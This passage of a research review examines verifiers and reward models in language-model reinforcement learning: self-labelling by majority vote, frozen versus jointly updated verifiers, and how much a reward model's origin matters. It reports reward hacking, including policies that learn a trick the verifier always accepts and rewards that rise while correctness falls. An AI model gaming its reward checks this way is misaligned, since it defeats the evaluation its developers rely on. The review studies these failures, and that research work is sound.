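The outside scores in this study came from models, which also have blind spots, so falling agreement doesn't necessarily mean falling accuracy. But the images probably did get worse, because the GenEval score dropped.

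### Frozen and updated verifiers without an answer key

Labels from a single model can still carry new information if they draw on more than one verdict. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems without using the correct answers. The model answers each problem 64 times. If at least 60% of the attempts agree, the most common answer becomes the label for training both the generator and the verifier. If fewer than 40% agree, the verifier checks the five most common answers eight times each, and the label is the most common answer that passes more than half of its checks. When agreement falls between these thresholds, the most common answer trains only the generator.

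The verifier's error rate rose above 35% during training when the verifier was frozen, but fell steadily when it was updated jointly with the policy. On the 2025 AIME, a math competition for American high-school students, the policy solved 18.2% of problems per attempt with joint updates and 9.8% with the frozen verifier. Before training, the model solved 7.8%, so most of the improvement depended on updating the verifier.

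This is the most direct comparison of the two approaches, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of fresh errors. The verifier started as a base model with no training in verification, so some of the gain from joint updates came from learning to verify at all and to give verdicts in the required format. A fairer baseline would have been a verifier trained well on the first policy's answers and then frozen. The generator and verifier also share one set of weights, so it isn't clear how completely the verifier was frozen.

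Agreement among a model's own answers can also mislead. Gupta and Joshi describe a longer run that used majority votes as labels. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Li and colleagues saw a similar fall, to about 40%, with plain majority voting, while their own method stayed at about 80%.

Occasional trusted labels helped in several of the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, though it mattered which problems were labelled and when. In one study, getting the right answers to 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. In another, the policy could learn a trick that the verifier always accepted. Using a perfect verifier on every tenth step kept the policy improving where it would otherwise have stalled, but preventing a collapse required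 using it on every second step. Even then, the policy continued to use the trick.

### Whether policy and reward model should share a base

A verifier can be a poor match for a policy even before training starts. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored reward models on a new benchmark, then used them to select answers and in reinforcement learning. When 113 of the models each picked the best of 16 answers, their benchmark scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. The scores were much worse at predicting results in reinforcement learning.

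For that test, the team trained the same policy, Tulu 3 8B, with each of 17 reward models. Those built on the Tulu models and trained on similar prompts raised the policy's average score from 54 to around 60, with little difference between those that had scored 50 on the benchmark and those that had scored 68. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve the policy, despite having some of the highest benchmark scores. Reward models trained only on a different collection of prompts also did worse. Tulu 3 8B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama Instruct model descend from the same Llama base model, so even a fairly small difference in origin was harmful.

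This doesn't necessarily contradict Lu and colleagues' finding that verifiers are best at checking models from other families. Their study measured how well general-purpose models filter finished answers, whereas Malik and colleagues measured what a policy learns from thousands of scores. A reward model that shares the policy's starting point may give more useful scores to the slightly different answers the policy produces as it learns, though the experiment didn't test this explanation. All 17 reward models used the same tokenizer as the policy, a requirement that excluded most other families, so the results don't show how well a reward model from an unrelated family would have worked.

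Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own policy's base model instead of downloading the finished reward model. This would also make it easier to retrain the reward model later.

### What remains unmeasured

Almost all the error rates in Gupta and Joshi's survey come from fixed collections of answers, but a verifier in reinforcement learning judges answers that keep changing. They argue that verifiers get worse as policies improve, partly based on Zhou and colleagues' comparison of fifteen generators, none of which was learning from the verifier's scores. Gupta and Joshi call this claim a hypothesis for verifiers that check answers against a key.

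The few measurements made during training give mixed results. With a weak judge of medical answers, the share of newly awarded points that were undeserved grew from 39% to 65%, but there was no such trend with a stronger judge. In a programming experiment, incomplete tests let some faulty programs through, but the share of reward that came from these programs didn't grow over 800 steps, possibly because the policy couldn't easily learn to produce faulty programs that would pass.

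Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report how often a verifier wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects the policy's own answers, both at the start and at the end of training. If the verifier wrongly accepts answers more often by the end, measuring how much of the increase comes from its outdated training would also require training a new verifier on the final policy's answers, with labels from experts or another independent source. The evidence so far comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters.
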